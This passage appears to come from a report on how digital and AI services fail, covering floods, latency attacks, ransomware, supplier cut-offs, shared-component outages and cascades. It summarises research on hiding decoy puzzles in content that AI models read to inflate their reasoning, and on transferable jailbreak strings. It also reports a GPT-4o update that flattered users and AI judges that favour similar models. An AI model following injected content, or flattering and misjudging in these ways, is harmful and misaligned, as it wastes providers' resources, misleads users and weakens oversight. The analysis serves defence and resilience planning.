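Cloudflare says its network has a capacity of 500 Tbps, about 16 times the size of the record attack. This comparison somewhat overstates the safety margin, because the capacity also has to carry ordinary traffic and is spread over more than 330 cities, an average of about 1.5 Tbps each. A flood that came mostly from one region would hit nearby sites hardest, so it might overload some of them long before it reached 500 Tbps. Still, Cloudflare absorbed the record attack, and a botnet would have to grow much larger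 to threaten its whole network.

A smaller organisation such as a hospital can't build 500 Tbps of network capacity for itself, so it rents a share of a larger provider's. This is sensible for each hospital, but it leaves more organisations dependent on the same few providers. Cloudflare protects more than 20 percent of the web, so a fault at Cloudflare can take down sites that it had kept online during attacks.

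### Cheap questions, expensive answers

AI companies also face ordinary floods of traffic. Paganini reports that in the last quarter of 2025, generative AI services were among the main targets of the largest attacks Cloudflare saw, behind only telecommunications and gaming. AI services also have a weakness of their own, because whoever asks a question largely determines how much work the computer does to answer it.

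A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires computation. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. A twenty-word question can therefore lead to a one-word reply or to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the provider may not know which until the model has finished.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys latency attacks, which exploit the amount of work a request can cause, and compares them with ordinary floods. A flood relies on volume, so defenders can count requests and block whoever sends too many. A latency attack can pass those filters because a single normal-sized, harmless-looking request can occupy the machine for minutes.

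The idea predates chatbots. In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use as much energy or time as possible while still giving its usual answer. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the team made some language models use about thirty times as much energy or time when they could inspect the models' inner workings. They also tested a commercial translation service without that access, and a single input increased its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

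Reasoning models let attackers trigger much more computation. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that hides a decoy puzzle in material that an AI application reads, such as a web page. The model works through the puzzle before answering the user's actual question. This multiplied the reasoning tokens by up to 46 on one set of reading-comprehension questions and by up to 12.7 with coding agents, while the answers stayed as expected. The user waits longer, and someone else pays for the extra tokens. Blocking suspicious customers won't help, because the requests come from the application's own users rather than the attacker. *OverThink* also tested defences, including filters and paraphrasing, and found them largely ineffective.

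Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained an AI model to write short, natural-looking questions that make other models reason at great length. They tested the questions on seven models with downloadable weights and three commercial models (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3). The models produced an average of 18,759 tokens in response, six to seven times as many as for normal questions. Filters that inspected both the questions and the answers caught fewer than 2 percent of the attack questions.

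In a simulation of a busy service, a tenth of the requests were malicious. They took up 64.3 percent of the computing time and roughly halved the rate at which the service handled everyone else's requests. To use that much time, each malicious request must have taken about 16 times as long as a normal one. Elsewhere the study reports only six or seven times as many tokens, so the simulation may have assumed fairly light normal requests. At a ratio of 6.5, the malicious tenth would take about 42 percent of the computing time. This would still be a serious loss for a provider with few idle chips, but a real provider could limit each account, put suspicious requests at the back of the queue or close the accounts sending them.

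Liu and colleagues point out that many users pay a flat monthly fee, so the provider bears nearly all the cost of an unusually long answer. Charging customers for every token would shift that cost to the attacker, but it wouldn't protect the victims of a hidden puzzle.

Slowing down a model doesn't necessarily make the service fail. Gu and colleagues list factors that determine whether it does, including the model's share of the total time, how much slack the system has, and what it does when an answer comes late. For example, a vehicle might have to react within 200 milliseconds, with its vision model normally taking 20 and everything else taking 80. If an attacker makes the model five times slower, the total rises to 180 milliseconds and the vehicle still reacts in time. If the model becomes ten times slower, the total is 280 milliseconds and the vehicle reacts too late, whereas a clerk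 using a chatbot might not notice a tenfold delay.

The obvious defence is to limit how much work any one request can cause. Gu and colleagues favour such "work budgets", but stress that the limit must apply before the step that uses the most computation. Cutting off a long answer saves no computation if the model has already done the reasoning. They also acknowledge that limits can hinder honest users. An engineer with a very hard problem needs long reasoning too, and that request may look much like an attack from outside. As people give AI harder work, a strict limit will interfere with more of it.

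The published evidence so far comes from experiments and simulations, so it is much weaker than the evidence for flooding attacks, millions of which have been recorded. These studies show that an attacker can make models waste computation, but not how long an attacker could keep a large commercial service down.

### Locking and destruction

Ransomware encrypts files so that they can be read only with a key, which the criminals then offer to sell. A wiper destroys the data. Both require a way into the victim's systems, so they are harder to carry out than a flood, but the damage remains after the attacker has gone. Physical attacks, such as the strikes on data centres in the Gulf, also leave lasting damage.

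NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, looked like ransomware but worked as a wiper. It entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread through their networks. Victims saw a demand for payment and an identification code to send in. Analysts soon found that the code was random, so nobody could use it to work out a decryption key, and paying could not recover the data. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

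The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Most of the publicly known cost fell on companies that were probably not the intended targets. FedEx lost about $400 million through its European delivery business, TNT. Three weeks after the attack, FedEx told investors that it couldn't estimate when TNT would be back to normal and that it might never recover some of the affected systems and data. The drug company Merck had to stop some production and borrowed doses of a vaccine from a US government stockpile. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, partly through luck.

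In 2024, attackers seeking money broke into Change Healthcare. They logged in on 12 February with stolen credentials, through a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity, and encrypted the company's systems on 21 February. Its owner, UnitedHealth, then completed the outage by cutting Change Healthcare's connections to everyone else so that the attack couldn't spread. Disconnecting was probably right, but it shows that defenders sometimes have to choose between causing an outage themselves and risking one caused by the attack.

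UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin, but this didn't bring the service back quickly. Andrew Witty, the company's chief executive, told US senators that the attack had also locked the backup systems. The intruder could reach the backups as well as the main systems, so the company couldn't fall back on them. Engineers rebuilt much of the system from scratch.

The company reported that electronic prescribing and pharmacy claims were working again after about two weeks. It began to reconnect the medical claims system in the fourth week, and didn't report the claims clearing service as fully restored until November. Meanwhile, doctors and hospitals were treating patients without getting paid, and UnitedHealth advanced them roughly $9 billion to keep them operating. UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, some 140 times the ransom.

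That ratio is typical, and it helps explain why locking files works as extortion. The victim compares the ransom with the cost of each day without the files rather than with their value, so paying can look rational even when the key may not work and the criminals may keep a copy of the data. In this case a second group of criminals demanded more money within weeks.

### When the supplier stops supplying

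In 1979, SÅRK, the Swedish committee on computer vulnerability, worried that foreign suppliers might withhold spare parts under political pressure. A computer of that period would have kept working until a part broke, so its owner would have had weeks or months to find another source. Many organisations now use software that runs on the supplier's machines and checks their right to use it every time they log in. The supplier can end the service within minutes without breaking into anything.

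Whether withdrawing a service counts as denial of service depends on who is a rightful user, which the two sides usually dispute. A supplier that obeys a sanctions order will argue that the customer has lost the right to the service. Either way, the effect is much the same for the people who can't open their email.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

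These versions are compatible, because Khan lost his account while the court kept its service. It remains unclear who decided to disconnect him, and whether the court would have done it without the threat of sanctions against its supplier. Either way, the court confirmed plans that autumn to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

The second case affected a whole company, Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The Russian company Rosneft owns nearly half of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and a few days later its staff lost their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara complained that it had paid for its licences in full and could no longer reach its own data. It went to the Delhi High Court, arranged email through an Indian provider, and got its Microsoft services back by the end of the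 month.

No Indian or American law seems to have required the suspension. An American supplier cut off an Indian customer because of a European decision, a risk that a refinery's managers would not easily have foreseen. The harm was limited because Nayara lost its office software rather than the refinery's controls. A company that also ran its plant or its payments through the same supplier would have had less time to go to court.

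AI models are even easier to withdraw, because most users never have a copy. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a maker of coding tools that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company had been given less than five days' notice. The US export control directive that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a government can also cut off a model's users in one step. Those users still had close substitutes. If the directive had covered all American providers, users in other countries would have been left with non-American models or models they could run on their own machines, and might have had very little time to set them up.

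### Cost, duration and reversibility

| | Cost to the attacker or supplier | Typical duration | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flooding** | Low, since booters and botnets are for hire | Usually minutes, sometimes days | The traffic stops, or someone filters it |
| **Locking or destruction** | Higher, since it requires a break-in | Weeks to months | A working key, good backups or a rebuilt system; some data may be lost for good |
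| **Withdrawal** | Almost nothing to carry out, but it costs the supplier trade and trust | From days to permanent | A decision by the supplier, a government or a court |

Whether an outage severely harms a society depends mostly on how long it lasts, and floods are hard to sustain. An attacker has to keep sending traffic, and every hour gives defenders more time to filter it and the police more time to trace it. A flood is most dangerous against something that people need within minutes, such as an emergency phone line, or when it distracts staff from a break-in elsewhere.

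Outages caused by locking and destruction last longer because the victim has to repair the damage. How long repairs take depends mostly on the victim's preparations, especially whether it kept backups where an intruder couldn't reach them. Sometimes even the attacker can't undo the damage. NotPetya's makers, for example, could not have restored the data it destroyed.

Withdrawal of service is in principle the easiest method to reverse, so it suits a government that wants concessions. Microsoft could restore Nayara's accounts because nobody had damaged them. But the customer can't speed up the restoration by working harder, as a hospital's engineers can after a ransomware attack. It can negotiate, sue or move to another supplier, and moving takes far longer if the only copy of its data is on machines it can no longer reach.

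Withdrawing a service also becomes less effective each time someone does it, because customers who see it happen start to look for alternatives, as the International Criminal Court did. This restrains a supplier who wants to stay in business, but much less so a government in a crisis or anyone who expects to need the tactic only once.

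## How one shared component can fail everywhere at once

The Change Healthcare outage was a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component, a flaw or a supplier. A shared flaw can make a backup useless. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two navigation computers so that one could take over if the other's hardware failed. Both ran the same program, which failed when it had to store a number in a space too small for it. The backup failed first, the main computer failed less than a tenth of a second later, and the rocket broke up about forty seconds into its flight.

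### Three providers and one shared cause

Suppose a company buys AI from three providers, and each is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, all three would be down at once for 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one millionth, of the time. The company would then have no AI for about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a single cause that hits all three together, such as a fault in a data centre they all rent. That cause alone takes all three down for 0.1 percent of the year, or nearly nine hours. Each provider is as reliable as before, but the company is without AI for about a thousand times as long.

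Reliability engineers have used this calculation, the beta-factor model, since the 1970s, when they developed it for nuclear plants. If *n* providers are each down a fraction *q* of the time, and a fraction *β* of that downtime is common to all of them, then all are down together for a fraction

*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ

of the time. Adding a provider shrinks only the second term. With independent outages, a fourth provider would cut the 32 seconds to about a third of a second. With a tenth of the downtime in common, it would leave the nine hours almost untouched. Even if only one ten-thousandth of the downtime were shared, the total would roughly double from 32 seconds to a little over a minute.

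An average of nine hours of downtime a year could also mean one outage of nearly four days every decade, which would probably do much more harm than losing one working day every year.

A customer can estimate *q* from a provider's record of past outages. *β* is much harder to estimate because it depends on the provider's suppliers and on those suppliers' suppliers.

### The case against monoculture

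In September 2003, *CyberInsecurity*, a paper by the security researcher Dan Geer and six colleagues, argued that Microsoft Windows had become a monoculture, like a region where every farmer plants the same crop. Most of the world's desktop computers shared the same flaws, so an attacker needed to find only one, and an infected machine could infect nearly any other it reached. The Blaster worm had spread through Windows computers this way a month earlier.

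Geer and colleagues also blamed Microsoft for tying its other programs closely to Windows, which made the software more complicated and harder for customers to replace. They proposed that no operating system run on more than half the computers in any critical industry or in government.

A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, and Geer lost his job at a security firm that had Microsoft as a client. The argument doesn't depend on either fact. A good counterargument is that a large supplier can afford better engineers and correct flaws faster than a small one. Also, a company that runs three operating systems must keep all three up to date, and if they are connected, an intruder may only need to break into the weakest.

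In a hypothetical region with 100 hospitals, each hospital runs its own records system, which is down for 20 hours a year at random times. If they all move to one large provider, their records are down for only 4 hours a year, but at the same time. Any single hospital should prefer the large provider, because it cuts that hospital's downtime by 80 percent. But with separate systems, five or more hospitals would be down together for only about two minutes a year, so patients could nearly always go elsewhere. During the shared provider's four hours of downtime, patients would have no unaffected hospital in the region to go to.

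The large provider is therefore safer on an average day, but its worst failures do more harm. Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse it is to lose 100 hospitals at once than to lose them one at a time. A hospital may be able to manage without its records system for four hours, but perhaps not for four days. Individual hospitals have little reason to weigh the risk of a simultaneous failure when choosing between the arrangements, because most of the extra risk falls on the region as a whole.

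### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American company whose Falcon software checks computers for intruders. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can monitor nearly everything that happens on the machine, but if it crashes, the whole machine crashes too. CrowdStrike regularly sends customers small files that describe new methods of attack.

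At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file for its Falcon security software. The file required Falcon to check 21 items of information, but the part of the program that gathered them supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing item, it read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted anything as the 21st item, so nobody had noticed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's automatic checker should have stopped the file, but a bug in the checker let it through. The company also sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first.

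CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then. Many crashed again every time they restarted, before they could download a correction. Someone had to start each of these in a restricted mode and delete the file, often after finding the key to its encrypted disk. If this took 15 minutes per machine, repairing all 8.5 million would take more than two million hours of work. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows customers' machines were back online. Delta Air Lines struggled to restore its crew scheduling and cancelled about 7,000 flights.

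The outage supports Geer's general argument better than it supports his remedy. Macs and Linux machines kept working, so companies with a mixture of systems had something to fall back on. But Windows machines without Falcon also kept working, and a spare computer was no help if it ran Falcon. The 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1 percent of all those running Windows. Limiting any operating system to a 50 percent share would have done nothing about Falcon, a much smaller product that was popular with airlines, banks and hospitals.

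### Cloudflare, November 2025

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 also began with a faulty file. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and one of its tools, Bot Management, is designed to distinguish human visitors from automated programs. The tool relies on a list of about 60 traffic features. A database query regenerates this list every five minutes.

Gergely's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* explains how an attempt to improve security caused an outage. Engineers changed the permissions on a database, which let an existing query see a second set of tables. The query then returned many more entries, pushing the list it produced past the fixed limit of 200 in Cloudflare's Bot Management. The programmers had not planned for that error, so Bot Management crashed and took down the software that passes traffic to customers' sites.

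At first, some of the regenerated files were good and some were bad, so servers failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time by coincidence, and the engineers suspected a coordinated attack by a botnet. They took two and a half hours to find the real cause and another hour to stop the bad files and send out a good one. Cleanup took another two and a half hours, so the outage lasted about six hours.

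The Cloudflare outage affected ChatGPT, Claude, X, Uber, Zoom and Spotify, among other services. Some of these companies compete and others are unrelated, and a customer who used both ChatGPT and Claude in case one failed would have had little reason to suspect that both depended on Cloudflare. Even Downdetector, a website where people report outages, was unavailable. Gergely notes that a site can keep a second network on standby, but has to pay for it even though it is mostly unused.

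A service that runs centrally may recover much faster than software installed on millions of separate computers, though its customers can do little except wait. Cloudflare's engineers could restore thousands of sites by replacing one file on their own network. CrowdStrike corrected its file within 78 minutes, but its customers then had to repair their machines one by one.

AI companies can break their own products in a similar way. In July 2026, OpenAI made a configuration update that was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use, and the service could no longer retrieve user data. ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, which other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models, all relied on the same login system, so the failure disrupted logins and caused errors in all three.

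### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI services failed within 80 minutes of one another. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that such outages are common, but rarely hit all three at once. The main times, in US Pacific time, were these:

| | Began | Ended | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
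| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., with further errors until 9:55 a.m. | A "routing error" for the first 34 minutes |

Anthropic reported errors in three models, Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The errors affected its website, API and tools for coding and office work. A spokesperson told Gizmodo about the "infrastructure issue" (*All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*), but the company declined to comment to WIRED.

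Grok was down on the web, on phones and on X. SpaceXAI apologised to its users and to unnamed "impacted compute partners". It did not disclose what went wrong in Memphis, although Elon Musk promised "corrective action", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable to some users, but its problems lasted longer than the period it gave for that error. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a second period of errors, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log, shows the incident closing at 9:55.

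Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all affected at once for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Claude's recovery. If only the routing error counts, the overlap was 34 minutes. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage, and its cloud service history showed none that day (CircleID, *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*).

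No common cause has been confirmed for the three AI companies' outages, and none of the companies linked its outage to the others'. An early report by the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, following the technology site 9to5Google, pointed to a suspected fault at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. But Azure's public dashboard showed no broad problem, and neither Amazon's cloud service nor Google's reported one. Cloudflare was also suspected, but it said its services were operating normally, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

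The fault in Memphis may have caused both Claude and Grok to fail. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre there, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). The two services began to fail seven minutes apart, and SpaceXAI's apology shows that the fault affected at least one company that rents its computers.

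However, Grok and Claude may not run in the same building. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that SpaceX rented out the whole site after having trouble connecting it to its other data centres. The buildings could still share a power supply or a network link, but nobody has said that they do. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Claude could have failed for some other reason.

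Memphis would not directly explain OpenAI's outage, which OpenAI blamed on a routing error. Some people on X suggested instead that Claude and Grok users had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. There may be a precedent from June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had outages on the same morning. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported that ChatGPT's outage lasted the longest, and Perplexity was apparently over capacity while ChatGPT was down. A surge in demand could have exposed the routing error, though there is no public evidence that it did.

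The companies might also share a supplier that reporters didn't think to check. On 23 July 2026, a failure during network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic to and from one region, causing errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. OpenAI (2026) did not name the provider in its summary. Service had begun to recover after three and a half hours when the provider's automatic DDoS protection caused a second disruption, which lasted another three hours.

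The timing could also have been a coincidence. Three independent services that were each down 1 percent of the time would overlap for 34 minutes only about once in 65 years, but real AI services have more bad days than that suggests. User reports to Downdetector, summarised in IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), show 39 days of high disruption for Claude in the first quarter of 2026 and two for ChatGPT. If those days fell at random, the two services would have a bad day together three or four times a year. The figures don't cover Grok, but if it had seven such days a quarter, as Gemini did, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would all have a bad day together about every four years. They would be disrupted in the same hour less often.

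That probably understates the chance of a coincidence, because OpenAI's outage may have been too small to count as a day of high disruption, and minor incidents happen much more often. Pulsetic classed OpenAI's outage as minor, with a peak of 11 user reports an hour. Claude's was major, with a peak of 185, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A shared fault in Memphis and an unrelated error at OpenAI would fit the public evidence fairly well, but so would several other explanations.

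The cause matters in preparing for the next outage, although it made no difference that morning to a company whose fallback for Claude was ChatGPT. A fault in Memphis would be a reason to choose providers with separate data centres, while a rush of users would be a reason to reserve capacity in advance. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, companies can't judge how likely such an outage is to happen again. This means they don't know the value of *β* in the earlier calculation.

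### The same model, the same mistakes

Two hospitals that keep their records with the same hosting company may lose access to them at once, but their doctors can still reach different conclusions about a patient. If both hospitals use the same AI model to read scans, and it overlooks a certain kind of tumour, both will miss it. Nobody will see an error message, and the model may be available 100 percent of the time by the usual measure.

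A shared model also weakens the checks people use to catch mistakes. If a reviewer misses one in 20 dangerous prescriptions, adding a second, equally good reviewer who checks independently reduces the misses to one in 400. But if both reviewers accept the same model's answer, they may still miss one in 20, and the second review adds only false confidence.

A provider can change a model's behaviour for everyone at once, much as CrowdStrike changed Falcon. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. People noticed this fault because it was obvious in ordinary conversation, but a slight tendency to recommend the wrong dose of a rarely prescribed drug could go unnoticed for much longer.

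Users of one model also share its weaknesses to attack. Someone who finds a text that makes the model ignore its instructions can try it on every product built on that model. Some attacks also work on models other than those they were developed on. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to develop strings of characters that made chatbots answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but only about 2 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. The *ReasoningBomb* questions, which make models reason at great length, worked on models from several companies. How much it helps to buy from a second company therefore depends on the attack.

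Adding a second AI model helps against ordinary errors only if the two models make different ones. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a similar problem in conventional software. They had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same specification. The programs were very reliable, but in a million tests they failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Programmers working independently had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

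AI models have more in common than those programs did, because companies train them on much of the same text and often use similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

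The 60 percent figure probably overstates how much the models share a defect. Some wrong answers would tempt people too. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a larger share of the best models' errors. Most work also has many more ways to be wrong than a multiple-choice test does.

Still, correlated errors are a serious problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models judging other models' answers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A bank that replaces a human checker with a second AI model may therefore catch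 fewer mistakes than the two models' separate error rates suggest, even if the models come from different companies and never have outages at the same time.

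## How a failure spreads from one system to the next

In a cascading failure, one system's failure causes another's. If two hospitals lose their records because they use the same provider, neither hospital's failure caused the other's. One test for a cascade is whether the second system would have kept working if someone had cut it off from the first beforehand. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed each Windows machine separately, so isolating a machine from its crashed neighbours would not have saved it. When a hospital loses power because a substation failed, the failure has cascaded, since the hospital would have kept its power if it had a working generator.

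Using suppliers with different software can help against failures that share a cause, but it helps much less against failures that spread from one system to another. If Claude's users did overload ChatGPT on 3 September 2026, as some people suspected, the two companies' separate software did not prevent it. Stopping a failure from spreading takes a barrier or a reserve, such as a fuse, a battery or a limit on how many requests a service will accept.

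### Four kinds of link

Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001). One kind, the physical link, exists when one system needs something another produces. For example, gas-fired power stations need fuel from gas facilities, many of which need electricity. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, power companies cut electricity to some gas facilities, which then supplied less fuel to power stations.

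A cyber link carries information, such as the signals that start a pipeline's pumps. A geographic link exists when systems are close enough for one local event to damage them all. In July 2001, for example, a freight train burned in a tunnel under Baltimore, and the accident damaged fibre-optic cables and broke a water main. Logical links, the fourth kind, cover everything else and mostly involve rules, prices and human decisions. For example, drivers who expect a fuel shortage may cause one by filling their tanks.

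By the test above, failures linked only by geography share a cause and don't spread from one system to the next. The Baltimore cables, for example, did not fail because the water main broke. Rinaldi and colleagues distinguished common-cause failures from cascading ones and added a third type, the escalating failure, in which a failure in one system worsens an unrelated failure in another. If a telephone line fails for some other reason, a flooded road can keep the repair crew away for two days.

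### When the survivors have to carry the load

A list of links doesn't show how far a failure will travel. In *Cascade-based Attacks on Complex Networks* (2002), Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai proposed a simple model of overload. The load on each node of a network is the number of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through it. Its capacity is a fixed margin above its normal load:

capacity = (1 + *α*) × normal load

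With *α* at 0.25, for instance, every node can carry 25 percent more than its usual load. When one node fails, the routes that used it shift to other nodes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too, so the routes shift again, and this continues until no node is overloaded.

Motter and Lai applied the model to a map of the power grid in the western United States. Removing the single most heavily loaded node could leave less than half of the network connected, even if every node had twice the capacity it normally needed. Removing a node at random did not cause such a collapse, because most nodes carry little load. The result therefore matters most when an attacker chooses the target. The model assumes that flow takes the shortest path, but electricity spreads over every available path, so the result isn't a forecast for the real grid.

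Five power lines can show how a failure spreads. Each has a capacity of 100, and if any line fails, the others share its load equally.

| Normal load on each line | Load on the rest after one fails | Load on the rest after two fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75: they hold | 100: they just hold |
| 78 | 97.5: they hold | 130: all fail |
| 82 | 102.5: all fail | 136.7: all fail |

The grid can survive the loss of one line only if each line carries a load of at most 80. At 78, losing a line means a minor repair, while at 82 it blacks out everyone. Yet on an ordinary day the two grids look almost the same. All the lines run well below capacity, and the owner of the second grid earns about 5 percent more from the same equipment. The President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection saw this problem on a larger scale in 1997, when companies were cutting their reserves to save money.

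Grid operators use a safety rule called N-1, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one component. The grid at 78 obeys the rule, but two simultaneous losses would still destroy it. To survive those, its owner would have to leave 40 percent of every line's capacity unused.

When five lines each carry 82 units and one fails, the other four have to carry all 410 units, but their total capacity is 400. Cutting off customers who use 10 units, about 2.4 percent of the load, prevents the collapse if it happens fast enough. Real grids have equipment that does this automatically, a process called load shedding.

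### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied what happens when two networks depend on each other. Their example was the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which power stations and the communications network that helped control them caused each other to fail.

In their model, every power node depends on one particular communications node, and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Suppose some power nodes fail at random. Their communications partners fail with them, which cuts other communications nodes off from the main body. Those stop working, so their power partners fail, and failures keep passing between the two networks until they stop or no working nodes are left.

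The collapse is much more abrupt than in a single network. In a large random network where each node has four links on average, random failures have to remove 75 percent of the nodes before the main connected body disappears, and it shrinks gradually on the way. When two such networks depend on each other, removing about 39 percent of the nodes in one is enough to destroy the main body of both. Just before that point, nearly a third of the nodes in each network still work. A few more failures then start a cascade that takes out almost all of them, so an operator watching the number of working nodes would get little warning.

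Later research showed that the model's result depends heavily on its assumption of very tight coupling. In a follow-up the same year, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin found that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can function without a partner in the other network. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Mert Korkali and colleagues replaced the abstract power network with one that followed the physics of a grid, and let the communications system help operators control a cascade. In all but the most extreme version of their model, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable.

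This criticism is convincing for short outages. Many telephone exchanges have batteries, and a substation that loses its data link can often keep running on local controls. But if the power stays off after the batteries run down and nobody delivers diesel for the generators, the exchange fails along with its substation. Real networks therefore behave more like the 2010 model the longer an outage lasts.

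### Retries

Software can also stay overloaded after the original fault is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Nathan Bronson and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. Retries are a common cause, because a program that gets no answer sends its request again, which adds to the load.

The pharmacy chain's server from the earlier example can handle 10,000 requests a second and normally receives 6,000. Suppose a network fault holds up every request for 30 seconds. When the fault clears, 180,000 requests are waiting. The server has room for another 4,000 a second, so if nobody retried, it would clear the queue in 45 seconds.

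But suppose each customer's app stops waiting after two seconds and tries once more. The server then receives 12,000 requests a second and handles 10,000, so the queue grows. It answers requests in order, and by the time it reaches each one, the app has stopped waiting. Every request fails and triggers a retry. The server is working at full capacity without serving any customers, although the network is fine and the number of customers is normal.

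To recover, the chain has to focus mostly on the queue rather than the network. If it admits fewer than 5,000 new requests a second, the server can handle even twice that number. The queue then shrinks, answers start to arrive in time, the retries stop, and the chain can let everyone back in. It could have prevented the problem by discarding requests that nobody was still waiting for.

Bronson and colleagues argued that engineers should treat the loop, rather than the fault that set it off, as the real cause, because many other faults could have started the same loop. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Lexiang Huang and colleagues found that failures of this kind accounted for at least four of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and software.

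### AWS, October 2025

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 started with an ordinary software bug and spread in several ways. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) gives an unflattering and unusually full account. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

Programs look up DynamoDB's addresses in a DNS record, which AWS updates automatically. One program writes plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program, running in separate places, apply the plans.

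That night, one copy was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, another copy put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy had checked that its plan was current when it started but didn't check again, so it overwrote the new plan with the old one. The other copy's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this emptied DynamoDB's main address record in the region. The software couldn't repair this by itself. AWS had added the extra copies for redundancy, and the fault came from the way two of them interacted.

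Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the record at 2:25 a.m. By then the failure had reached EC2, which rents virtual servers to customers. A management program keeps a "lease" on each physical machine and has to use DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Servers already running carried on, but the leases gradually expired, and AWS couldn't start new servers on machines without a lease.

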